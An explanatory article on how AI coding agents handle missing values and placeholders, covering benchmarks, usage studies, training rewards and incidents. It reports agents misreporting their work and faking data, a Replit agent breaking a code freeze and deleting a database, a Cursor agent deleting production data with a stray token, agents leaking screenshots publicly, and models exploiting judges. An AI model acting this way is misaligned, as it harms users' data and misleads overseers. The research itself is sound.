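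The benchmark in *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) instructs models never to invent missing arguments, but its harness also forces them to call a particular tool, so they can't simply decline or ask. The placeholder test should use an ordinary ticket with no advice about blanks and keep the question tool available until the launch. In some runs, the colleague should reply "We haven't decided yet". When the stakes are high, the agent should then not launch the service.

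Once the basic comparison works, researchers could replace the braces with TODO or put a dummy value in the payout account. They could also put the correct limit elsewhere in the repository to see whether the agent looks for it before asking. Changing one thing at a time would show whether agents recognise some kinds of placeholder more reliably than others.

By the usual statistical standards, the test would need about 80 runs of each version to distinguish a silent-guess rate of 40% from one of 20%, and about 290 to distinguish 30% from 20%. Most of these runs should use different tickets, each written in all four versions, because running the invoicing ticket 290 times would show only how an agent treats that ticket. Some repeats are still necessary. When Kovalenko and Redchych ran the same open models twice under conditions that turned out to make no difference, between 22 and 147 of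 the 800 results changed.

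## What has happened in real use

Researchers can count an agent's wrong guesses in a test because they know what belongs in every blank, but nobody keeps an answer key for everyday work. The evidence from real use comes from logs of how people use agents, scans of prompts and code, and accounts of particular failures. Logs can show how often an agent asks for missing information, but not how often it should have asked. Scans can find bad values in files, but usually can't show whether they did any harm. An account of a failure can trace the damage back to the missing information, but can't show how common the mistake is. Most of the missing information in these sources wasn't marked by a placeholder.

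### How often Claude Code stops to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the largest sample, about 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. It compares how often Claude asked for clarification with how often users interrupted Claude, counting by turns. A turn ends when Claude finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted, and the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Claude also rated how complex each user's goal was.

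Claude asked questions more than twice as often on the most complex goals as on the simplest ones. The software company Cosmic reports that on the most complex goals, Claude asked a question in 16.4% of turns and the user interrupted in 7.1%.

Claude asks more questions on harder tasks, which is encouraging, but harder tasks also involve more decisions. An agent that asked about one in fifty decisions, chosen at random, would show the same rise. Anthropic warns that Claude may not stop at the right moments, may ask unnecessary questions, and may ask more because of product features such as Plan Mode.

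The reasons for stopping are more informative. Anthropic took 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions and had Claude work out why each one ended. These were the most common reasons:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or give it technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
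| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | The user wanted to take the next step | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

About a quarter of Claude's stops were for an incomplete request or a missing credential. Users most often interrupted because Claude lacked context or had got something wrong. Some of those interruptions must have been about gaps that Claude hadn't noticed or had filled with a guess. Anthropic puts missing context and corrections in one category, so the table doesn't show how many.

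Users also supervise Claude differently as they gain experience. New users let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they are watching the work and stepping in when necessary. Users can catch visible mistakes this way, but they can't tell by looking at a retry limit of 3 whether Claude found it in the project or made it up.

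Anthropic also examined nearly a million tool calls made through its public API. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, so a wrong guess in the rest should usually be easy to fix. But that is still about 8,000 calls, and Claude judged whether each call was reversible without seeing the whole sequence. For example, changing the retry limit in a file looks reversible even if the next call launches the service.

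These figures are getting old, and they all concern Anthropic's models. Anthropic has since made auto mode the default in Claude Code, which may have changed how often it stops. Anthropic has also analysed about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, but mainly looked at what people use Claude Code for and whether they succeed. OpenAI and Google don't appear to have published comparable rates for their coding agents.

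### What developers complain about

Some evidence about other companies' agents comes from chat histories that developers made public. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories, including sessions with Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and Codex. They used GPT-5.4 to find episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it did. After a second pass removed claims that the conversation didn't support, 16,118 episodes remained. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

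The agent misread what the developer wanted in 27% of the episodes, and in 44% of those the developer had left out something important. That is about 12% of all episodes, or roughly 1,900. One developer who asked for pagination wanted separate numbered pages, but the agent built a page that kept loading more items as the user scrolled. The agent's reading was reasonable, which is probably why it didn't ask. The 12% is approximate because GPT-5.4's labels for the cause of an episode matched the experts' only 72% of the time.

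Developers complained more often that an agent had broken an explicit instruction (38% of episodes). Some of these complaints were about agents that kept asking for confirmation after being told not to. In another 23%, the agent had misreported its own work, for example by saying that it had succeeded when it hadn't. Such misreporting undermines declared assumptions, which help only if the agent's reports are accurate. Tang and colleagues found that the overall rate of problems fell over time, but inaccurate reports made up a growing share of them.

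Tang and colleagues also cite a study of command-line sessions by Baumann and colleagues, in which users interrupted the agent in 5% of interactions but pushed back against its output in 41% of turns. If that is typical, developers usually notice wrong assumptions only after the agent has finished.

Like Anthropic's tool calls, most of these episodes did no lasting damage. Tang and colleagues classified 90.5% of them as lost effort or trust. But they counted a problem only if the developer mentioned it in the chat, so a wrong retry limit that a developer corrected in the file without mentioning it would not appear in the data.

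### Slots in real prompts

Scans avoid that problem because they don't depend on anyone complaining. Mao and colleagues studied 2,163 prompt templates from a January 2024 snapshot of open-source projects on GitHub. They kept only projects with at least five stars and an update within the past year, which removed many abandoned experiments. The collection includes software from Uber and Microsoft.

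The vague names "text" and "input" made up 4.44% and 2.35% of the slot names. Mao and colleagues argue that such names confuse developers, who have to read the whole template to learn what belongs in the slot. That is plausible, but they didn't measure how many errors vague names cause.

The researchers did test something similar. Many templates ask the model to return its answer as named fields in JSON, a common data format, and each field is a blank for the model to fill. The researchers wrote each of 15 filled-in prompts in three ways, and reviewers scored the content of the answers from 1 to 5.

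| What the prompt specified | Llama 3 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| JSON only | 3.70 | 3.50 |
| JSON and the field names | 4.02 | 4.30 |
| JSON, the field names and a description of each field | 4.47 | 4.53 |

Names helped, and descriptions helped further. For example, a model given only the name "timestamp" still had to guess which date format to use. The test was small and the models are now old, but the lesson probably applies to placeholders in specifications too. Someone who has to leave `{{TEXT}}` in a file could add a comment explaining what it is for.

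The position of a slot may affect whether a model notices that it is empty. About 60% of the slots for a user's question were in the last third of the template. If the software left one empty, the model would get a page of instructions with no question at the end, which is hard to miss. An empty slot for background information in the middle of the page would be easier to overlook. Strict templating would stop either prompt before it reached the model.

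Many developers had also written their own rules about missing information. About 36% of the templates contained constraints, and the most common type prohibited certain behavior. One rule required the model to admit when it didn't know the answer rather than make one up. Another allowed it to infer an answer as long as it made this clear. So application developers disagree, much as the AI companies do, about whether a model should leave a gap unfilled or make an assumption and state it. The templates can't show whether the models obeyed these rules, or how often a slot stayed empty in use.

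### The same secret in a thousand apps

Almost every web application needs a secret key to check whether a visitor is really logged in. Users who ask a model to build an application rarely supply one, so the model has to choose what to put there.

Invicti's *Security issues in vibe-coded web applications* (2025) shows which secrets and login details models tend to fill in. An Invicti researcher had models including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro generate 20,656 applications, varying the theme, programming language and framework. The prompts asked for production-ready software. The string "supersecretkey" appeared in 1,182 of the applications, or 5.7%. GPT-5 most often used "supersecretjwt". Models also reused login details such as admin@example.com with the password "password".

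Anyone who knows an application's secret can pose as its administrator. In one of the generated applications, a restaurant ordering system, a stranger could then control the orders and the menu. A program that checks only whether the field is filled would accept the secrets, and the application works with them.

None of these applications was a live product, so the study can't show how many real businesses use such keys. The count includes every appearance of the string, even some that a careful developer might replace before launch. But it covers only one string, and Invicti found that each model tended to repeat its own set of strings. Invicti sells a scanner that looks for these secrets, so it has a reason to stress the problem, but it has published the applications so that others can check.

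A placeholder for a secret key is unusual because any long random string can fill it, as long as no one else knows the string. An agent therefore shouldn't ask about the key or search the project for clues. It should have the software generate a random key at installation, or leave a value that stops the software from launching, like the `ACCOUNT-NOT-SET` example.

People make this mistake too. Websites built with Microsoft's ASP.NET use a secret called a machine key. In February 2025, Microsoft reported that developers had copied keys from public documentation and code into their own sites, and that it had found more than 3,000 such keys in public. That September, Google's Mandiant security team described a break-in at a site that ran on Sitecore, a system for managing web content. The site had run for years, with no visible problem, on a sample key from a Sitecore deployment guide published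 in 2017 or earlier. The key let the intruders run their own programs on the server. Sitecore has since changed its software to generate a unique key for each installation.

Agents also make the opposite mistake and put a real secret where a placeholder belongs. IBM cites a 2026 report by the security company GitGuardian, which found that code changes made with Claude Code exposed secrets more than twice as often as changes people made alone. These were real changes in public repositories, so the evidence is closer to everyday use than Invicti's. But people who use Claude Code may be less experienced or work on different kinds of projects, so the agent may not be responsible for the whole difference.

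### When agents worked around a gap

Heaton (2026) describes the widest-reaching incident in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself*. Developers often ask an agent to change a page and show them screenshots from before and after. GitHub's command-line program could add text to a pull request, which is a proposed code change awaiting review, but couldn't attach an image. Agents working in a terminal also couldn't drag the image into a browser window, as a person could, so some created a new public repository, uploaded the screenshots there and linked to them.

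The security company Glow found that more than 13,000 internal images, from developers at over 300 organisations, had become public in this way. They included customer billing records and an internal payments console. Glow reproduced the behaviour in its laboratory, where the agent wrote that it had to host the images elsewhere so that reviewers could see them.

The request didn't specify where the screenshots could safely be stored, and nothing in it marked that information as missing. The agents could have saved the screenshots on the developer's computer and said that they couldn't attach them, which would have taken about a minute of the developer's time. Instead the work looked complete, and a reviewer who sees the right screenshot has little reason to check where it is stored. Companies also had trouble finding the leak, because 93% of cases were in repositories under an employee's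 personal username.

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. Its founder, Crane, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and its backups with a single request to the hosting company Railway. According to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”*, the agent tried to fix a credential mismatch by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it had come across. The company hadn't realised that the token allowed this. PocketOS eventually recovered its data. The Verge advises caution about the details, since some come from the chatbot's own explanation.

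The agent searched before it acted, which is normally good practice. But the token showed only what the agent could do, not what the company wanted it to do. The usage data suggests that agents often handle credential problems better, since 12% of Claude Code's stops were to request missing credentials or access. One incident isn't enough to determine whether Cursor, the model or the task explains the difference.

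ProPublica found that AI models had invented contract values in a review at the US Department of Veterans Affairs. In 2025, the department had 30 days to review all its contracts, and an engineer wrote a program that used the models to help. The program didn't give the models the full text of each contract. They valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth only thousands of dollars.

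This program called a model and wasn't a full agent, but it faced the same choice when it couldn't find an amount. The errors would have been easy to catch. At the listed amounts, the 1,100 contracts would have been worth more than $37 billion in total, and a count of repeated values would have shown the same figure over and over. If the program had left the amount blank, somebody would have looked it up. The errors came to light because ProPublica obtained the code and instructions and had experts review them, which rarely happens with an internal tool.

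Made-up data also appeared in a July 2025 incident, though most of that incident didn't involve missing information. The investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. In posts that TechTarget quotes, he complained that the agent "kept covering up bugs and issues by creating fake data, fake reports". The agent later disobeyed an instruction to change nothing during a code freeze and deleted a live database. According to the AI Incident Database, it also wrongly claimed that the deletion couldn't be reversed, which delayed the recovery. If the agent didn't know whether the deletion could be reversed, it should have said so.

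### Placeholders that reached the public

Only two of the better-documented cases involve something close to a literal placeholder, and neither did much harm. The first is described in *How to check AI agent work before it goes public* (2026) by Rogue Agents, a tiny business of several AI agents and one human founder. The first version of its website displayed statistics and customer testimonials that an agent had invented as placeholders, which the company later removed. It had no paying customers at the time of writing, so few people can have been misled.

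The account is first-hand in the sense that the company's AI persona wrote it. It omits who noticed the false figures and how long they were online. The agents must now write `[NEEDS REAL FIGURE]` when they lack a number, with a note of what is needed, and someone searches for that marker before anything goes out. This remedy is sensible because the marker would look wrong even on the finished site, where visitors could believe an invented testimonial that had fooled nobody in a draft.

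*The Only Comment on My Post About Reviewing AI Was a Bot* describes a second case. The web developer friga had written a post about the need to check AI-generated websites, and the only reply was a set of instructions for writing a casual reply. The instructions specified one or two sentences, a lowercase first letter and a reaction to "the video", although the post had no video. The account had apparently posted the prompt instead of the comment it was meant to produce. It is unclear whether a program or a person made the mistake.

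The reply did no harm, and friga worried more about the times when such a system works. A bland, friendly comment ending in a question would have looked real and probably have received an answer.

### Guesses that leave no record

Guesses that fail are also more likely to be reported than guesses that work. Suppose 1,000 companies gave an agent the invoicing ticket, and every agent silently took the payout account from an old invoice. At the 90% success rate used earlier, about 900 launches would go well and nobody would write about them. About 100 would send money to the wrong account, and a few of those might make the news. Someone who read only the news would think such guesses always fail, while a manager at one of the 900 companies would think they work.

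Needless questions are even less likely to be recorded. If an agent asks whether example.com is correct in a test file, someone loses ten minutes and forgets about it. The complaints about repeated confirmation requests in Tang and colleagues' data are a rare exception. Published incidents therefore strongly support asking more often, but they contain almost no evidence of how much the extra questions would burden users.

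Which mistakes get reported also depends on how they are found. Glow could find the screenshots because the repositories were public. If the agents had uploaded them to a private account with an outside service, the companies would still have lost control of their data, but Glow's search would have missed it. Security companies also look for problems their products detect, and reporters are more likely to cover a deleted database than a wrong footer. This may be why there are so few reports about visible placeholders. A reader who sees {{COMPANY_NAME}} at the top of an invoice knows at once that something is wrong, and somebody usually fixes it without reporting it publicly.

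A team can get a fairer picture by picking 50 of its own finished tickets at random, listing every value that wasn't in the original request, and tracing each one to a file, a person's answer or a declared assumption. Any value with no source is a silent guess, even if it's right. The team could also ask the people who answered the agent's questions which ones they would rather not have been asked. If the team found no silent guesses, as many as about 6% of all its tickets could still contain one, because the sample is small. That rate might be acceptable for retry limits but not for payout accounts.

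## Training agents to ask about the right gaps

An agent that silently guesses may be doing what its training rewarded. Developers train coding agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. If code that passes every test scores 1 and everything else scores 0, the agent can earn a reward by guessing but not by reporting the gap instead.

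Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at the invoicing ticket with the retry limit missing and nobody to ask. In 50 attempts it stops and reports the gap. In the other 50 it picks a number, and one guess in ten is right. Only the five correct guesses earn a reward. The 45 wrong guesses and the 50 reports all score 0, so guessing never scores worse than reporting the gap.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that when answers are scored only as right or wrong, declining to answer is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer. A request for clarification gets no credit either. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, including SWE-bench, score answers this way. The proof explains the incentive to guess, but it doesn't measure how much of any model's guessing comes from its training.

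Kalai and colleagues propose taking points away for wrong answers. The instructions would state a confidence threshold $t$. A right answer would score 1, "I don't know" would score 0, and a wrong answer would lose $t/(1-t)$. A model with probability $p$ of being right then expects

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $p$ is above $t$. If $t$ is the threshold from the expected-cost rule, $1 - C/L$, the penalty works out at $L/C - 1$. With the earlier figures for the invoicing service, a wrong retry limit would lose 3 points and a wrong payout account 999.

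Kalai and colleagues consider penalties based on real harm impractical because the harm depends on the task and the user. They would accept an arbitrary threshold as long as the instructions state it. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but an agent handling a live ticket would still have to find out how much harm a wrong account number would cause.

The incentive changes if somebody answers the agent's questions during training. An agent that asks for the retry limit and then passes the tests earns the full reward, so even a right-or-wrong score favours asking over guessing. But that score doesn't penalise questions, so the agent has no reason to ask the user fewer of them.

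### Rewarding the questions themselves

Trinh and colleagues used HiL-Bench to train Qwen3 32B, an open model, to ask better questions. They used LoRA, which trains only a small set of extra weights and leaves the original model unchanged. They trained one version on 120 SQL tasks and another on 120 software engineering tasks, and kept another 30 of each kind for testing.

Ask-F1 would have made a poor reward because it gives one number at the end of a task, with no sign of which questions helped. The researchers split it into parts:

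1. A question that targets a blocker earns 0.3.
2. An irrelevant question, or one about a blocker the agent has already resolved, loses 0.1.
3. At the end, the agent earns the share of the blockers that it asked about.

For example, an agent might ask five questions on a task with four blockers. Three address different blockers, one is irrelevant and one is a repeat. The agent scores 3 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.7 for its questions and 3/4 = 0.75 for coverage, a total of 1.45. It would score 2.2 if it asked exactly one question about each blocker, and 0 if it asked nothing.

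Passing the task adds nothing to the reward, so an agent has no incentive to guess. However, it could also submit broken code and still receive the full reward of 2.2.

Elfeki and colleagues reported in their announcement that training raised Ask-F1 by 28 points on SQL tasks and 17 on software engineering tasks. Each version of the model also improved on the kind of task it hadn't been trained on.

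| Ask-F1 on | Before training | After training on the same kind of task | After training on the other kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL | 18% | 46% | 30% |
| Software engineering | 4% | 21% | 12% |

The last column comes from chart labels in Elfeki and colleagues' paper, so it is less certain than the rest. Pass@3 rose from 11% to 24% on SQL and from 1% to 7% on software engineering. With 30 test tasks of each kind, those gains are about four more SQL tasks and two more software tasks, which is encouraging but limited evidence.

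Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it couldn't resolve, rather than rules specific to databases or code. The transfer between domains supports this conclusion, but a simpler explanation also fits. Both kinds of task have the same question tool, the same simulated colleague and at least three blockers each. A model could learn that asking several specific questions always helps in this setting, and that habit would raise its score in both domains.

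Precision rose along with recall, so the model wasn't just asking more often. HiL-Bench has no tasks without gaps. Such tasks would help separate the two explanations, because an agent that had learned to recognise gaps would ask no questions on them.

The reward also favours asking more strongly than Ask-F1 does. On a task with four blockers, a question that hits a new blocker adds 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 and a miss subtracts 0.1, so asking raises the expected reward if the question has more than about a 15% chance of hitting a new blocker. An agent that finds all four blockers with 16 questions and an agent that finds one blocker with its only question both have an Ask-F1 of 40%, but the first earns a reward of 1.0 and the second earns 0.55.

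### Which gaps deserve a question

HiL-Bench's reward gives the same 0.3 for every blocker. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) investigated which missing details most affect whether an agent can fix a software problem, and which a user can supply. They took 112 GitHub issues that expert reviewers had judged badly underspecified and sorted the missing information into six categories.

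| Category | Example of what is missing | Share of issues | Weight in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error information | The error message | 65% | 0.340 |
| Implementation details | Which functions to change | 37% | 0.184 |
| Version or environment | The version that has the bug | 3% | 0.163 |
| Reproduction steps | The command that triggers the bug | 12% | 0.143 |
| Expected behaviour | The correct output | 33% | 0.105 |
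| External references | The contents of a linked page | 15% | 0.065 |

The paper is inconsistent about two of these shares. Its table gives 65% for error information and 33% for expected behaviour, but its text reverses the two figures. Vijayvargiya and colleagues argue that the details people most often leave out are not the ones agents most need. If the table is right, error information is both the detail most often left out and the one agents most need, which makes their argument much weaker.

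To set the weights, the researchers had GPT-5 rewrite issues with some categories of information removed, then ran an agent on 700 of the rewritten versions without letting it ask questions. Its success rate fell from 43.8% on the full issues to 23.7%. They then estimated each category's contribution with Shapley values, a way of dividing credit for a result among the factors behind it. Error information had the highest estimate, but the margins of error overlap, and the researchers call the ranking only an indicative trend.

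A question counted as answerable if the full issue contained the answer and the shortened one didn't. Answerable questions tended to ask for something the user could see or copy, such as an error log. Questions about the order in which the program's internal components run were less useful, because people who report bugs rarely know that order.

The researchers used all this to train CLARITI, a model with 8 billion parameters that asks its questions before a separate agent starts coding. Its reward is the average of four scores:

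- the share of questions that the issue doesn't already answer
- the share that aren't generic or repetitive
- the share that the user can answer
- the importance of what the questions ask about, using the weights in the table

A set of questions that scores too low at one stage gets no reward for later stages. Each stage's score is an average over the questions, so weak questions lower it, which discourages padding. But unlike the HiL-Bench reward, this reward has no term for coverage, so one excellent question can score as well as four excellent ones.

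On 250 shortened issues, CLARITI did about as well as a much larger model:

| Who asks the questions | Issues solved | Questions per issue |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, with the full issue | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI led GPT-5 by three issues, which could easily be chance. The better result is that it needed 41% fewer questions. It asked about error information in 26.4% of its questions, compared with 10.2% for GPT-5. But only about 37% of its questions were answerable, so a user would typically get two useless questions for every useful one.

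When the researchers removed answerability from the reward, the success rate fell to 24.4%, barely better than with no questions. Removing importance instead lowered it to 32.0%. Both parts seem to matter, though it isn't clear why. Without the answerability reward, the share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%, which seems too small a change to explain a 12-point drop in the success rate.

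The weights themselves wouldn't suit the invoicing service. They come from bug reports, where an error message is often the best clue, and they measure the effect on whether tests pass. A missing payout account produces no error message, and a test that accepts any nine digits would pass with the wrong account.

### Judging a question by where it leads

Developers also train models on people's choices between two replies, and this too may encourage guessing. A rater who sees a complete answer next to a clarifying question can't tell what answer the question would have led to, and may well prefer the complete one. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) let the conversation continue before anyone chose between the replies.

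The method compares direct answers with clarifying questions, using simulated users who mean different things by the same ambiguous question. When the model asks a clarifying question, each user replies, and the model then gives each a final answer. The method prefers the response that satisfies the most users, and chooses a direct answer if there is a tie. Suppose ten people ask who won the football, and nine of them mean the same sport. A direct answer about that sport satisfies nine people, while a clarifying question can lead to the right answer for all ten, so the method prefers the question. If all ten mean the same sport, both responses can satisfy everyone, so it prefers the direct answer.

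The tie-break barely discourages questions, since satisfying one more user in ten is enough to justify asking all ten. That would be a good policy when the missing detail is a payout account, but it would annoy users when the gap is in a footer.

On trivia questions, the method improved answer accuracy by 4% to 5% over standard training, and the models' judgement of when to ask by 3%. These gains are modest, but Zhang and colleagues could also check whether their models asked unnecessarily, because 788 of the 1,960 test questions had only one answer.

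Rajput and Vogelstein (2026), in *Pareto-Dominant Clarification*, trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model to pass as many tests as possible while keeping the average number of questions per task within a limit. Each question carried a penalty, which rose when a batch of attempts went over the limit and fell when a batch came in under it. A team therefore only has to choose the limit, because the penalty is adjusted during training.

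Before training, the model passed 69.0% of tests and asked 0.86 questions per task. After two training runs with a budget of 0.75 questions per task, it passed about 75% and 76% while asking slightly fewer questions. A budget of 0.5 roughly halved the number of questions and left the pass rate about the same as before training. With a budget of 0.25 or no budget, the model did worse than before training, and budgets above one question per task brought no further gain.

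Better questions explain only part of the improvement. When the trained and untrained models each asked exactly one question, the trained model still scored 7.1 points higher, and some of that gap probably comes from better programming. Every test problem was incomplete or unclear, so the results don't show whether the trained model would avoid asking questions when a request is complete.

The budget counts questions rather than messages, so the agent can't evade it by packing five questions into one message. But a person might prefer the single message. Using the invented figures from earlier, a fairer penalty would be 8 minutes per message plus 2 minutes per question.

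### What a reward for questions can get wrong

An agent that earns points for questions may ask for things it could have looked up. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) analyses this choice mathematically, for an agent that can either search for a missing requirement or take a penalty for asking a person. In one example, the best policy is to ask at once if the penalty is 1.5 or less, after three failed searches if it is 8, and after six if it is 60. If the penalty is very low, the agent should therefore ask for the company's name before opening the repository.

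None of the four training experiments measured whether agents learn to search for an answer before asking. In HiL-Bench, an agent would lose 0.1 in reward for asking about the company name, but the answers to the blockers are never in the files, so the agent never learns that a search can replace a question. CLARITI's reward penalises questions that the issue already answers, but not questions that only the code answers.

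Some evidence suggests that agents without this training ask needless questions. *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026) tested agents that turn written briefs into engineering design problems. Letting the main model ask questions corrected all six of its remaining misreadings, but the model also asked 45 questions about briefs that were already complete.

The researchers then allowed questions only about details that the agent had labelled as assumed. This eliminated the needless questions, but it also lost three correct results because the agent labelled some details as assumed and then didn't ask about them. The researchers suggest that the software could track unanswered assumptions instead of relying on the agent to raise them. This would be fairly easy for visible placeholders, since a harness could list every {{COMPANY_NAME}} and TODO before work starts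 and hold the launch until each has a source.

An agent can also learn to ask questions that score well with the model judging them but don't help with the task. Vijayvargiya and colleagues describe several ways this can happen. A model told that a build fails with exit code 1 can ask which exit code the build returns. The user can answer that question, but the answer adds nothing, so the reward checks for redundancy first. A model can also learn one stock question about software versions and ask it every time, so the reward penalises similar questions about different issues. They trained CLARITI with Qwen3 32B as the judge and tested it with GPT-5, which makes it less likely that the model only learned one judge's quirks.

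HiL-Bench has less protection against a model that learns to exploit its judge. Trinh and colleagues checked the judge against human labels, but not specifically on questions from a model trained to get past it. The higher pass rates don't rule out exploitation either. If the trained model finds a vague wording that the judge accepts, it receives the real answer and can then pass the task honestly, while a human colleague might just reply "What do you mean?" Having people read a sample of the trained model's questions would be an easy way to check.

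An agent trained on unmarked gaps may not learn to leave a correct template alone, and nobody appears to have measured this. Because HiL-Bench bans explicit placeholders, an agent can't learn from its training tasks to tell an unfilled {{COMPANY_NAME}} in a live configuration from a {{username}} that belongs in its file. An agent that has learned to ask about every missing value might ask what to put in place of {{username}}.

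Adding templates whose slots should stay unfilled to the training would help, but HiL-Bench's penalty for unnecessary questions is probably too small for an agent to learn to tell these slots from real gaps. Suppose half of the tickets have a real gap in a live file and the other half have a slot that should stay. Asking about a real gap earns 0.3 + 1 = 1.3, and asking about a slot that should stay loses 0.1. An agent that always asks averages 0.60, while one that first works out what the file is for and asks only about real gaps averages 0.65. A penalty of 0.5 would widen that difference from 0.05 to 0.25, but it could also make the agent too reluctant to ask about real gaps, as happened with Rajput and Vogelstein's smallest budgets.
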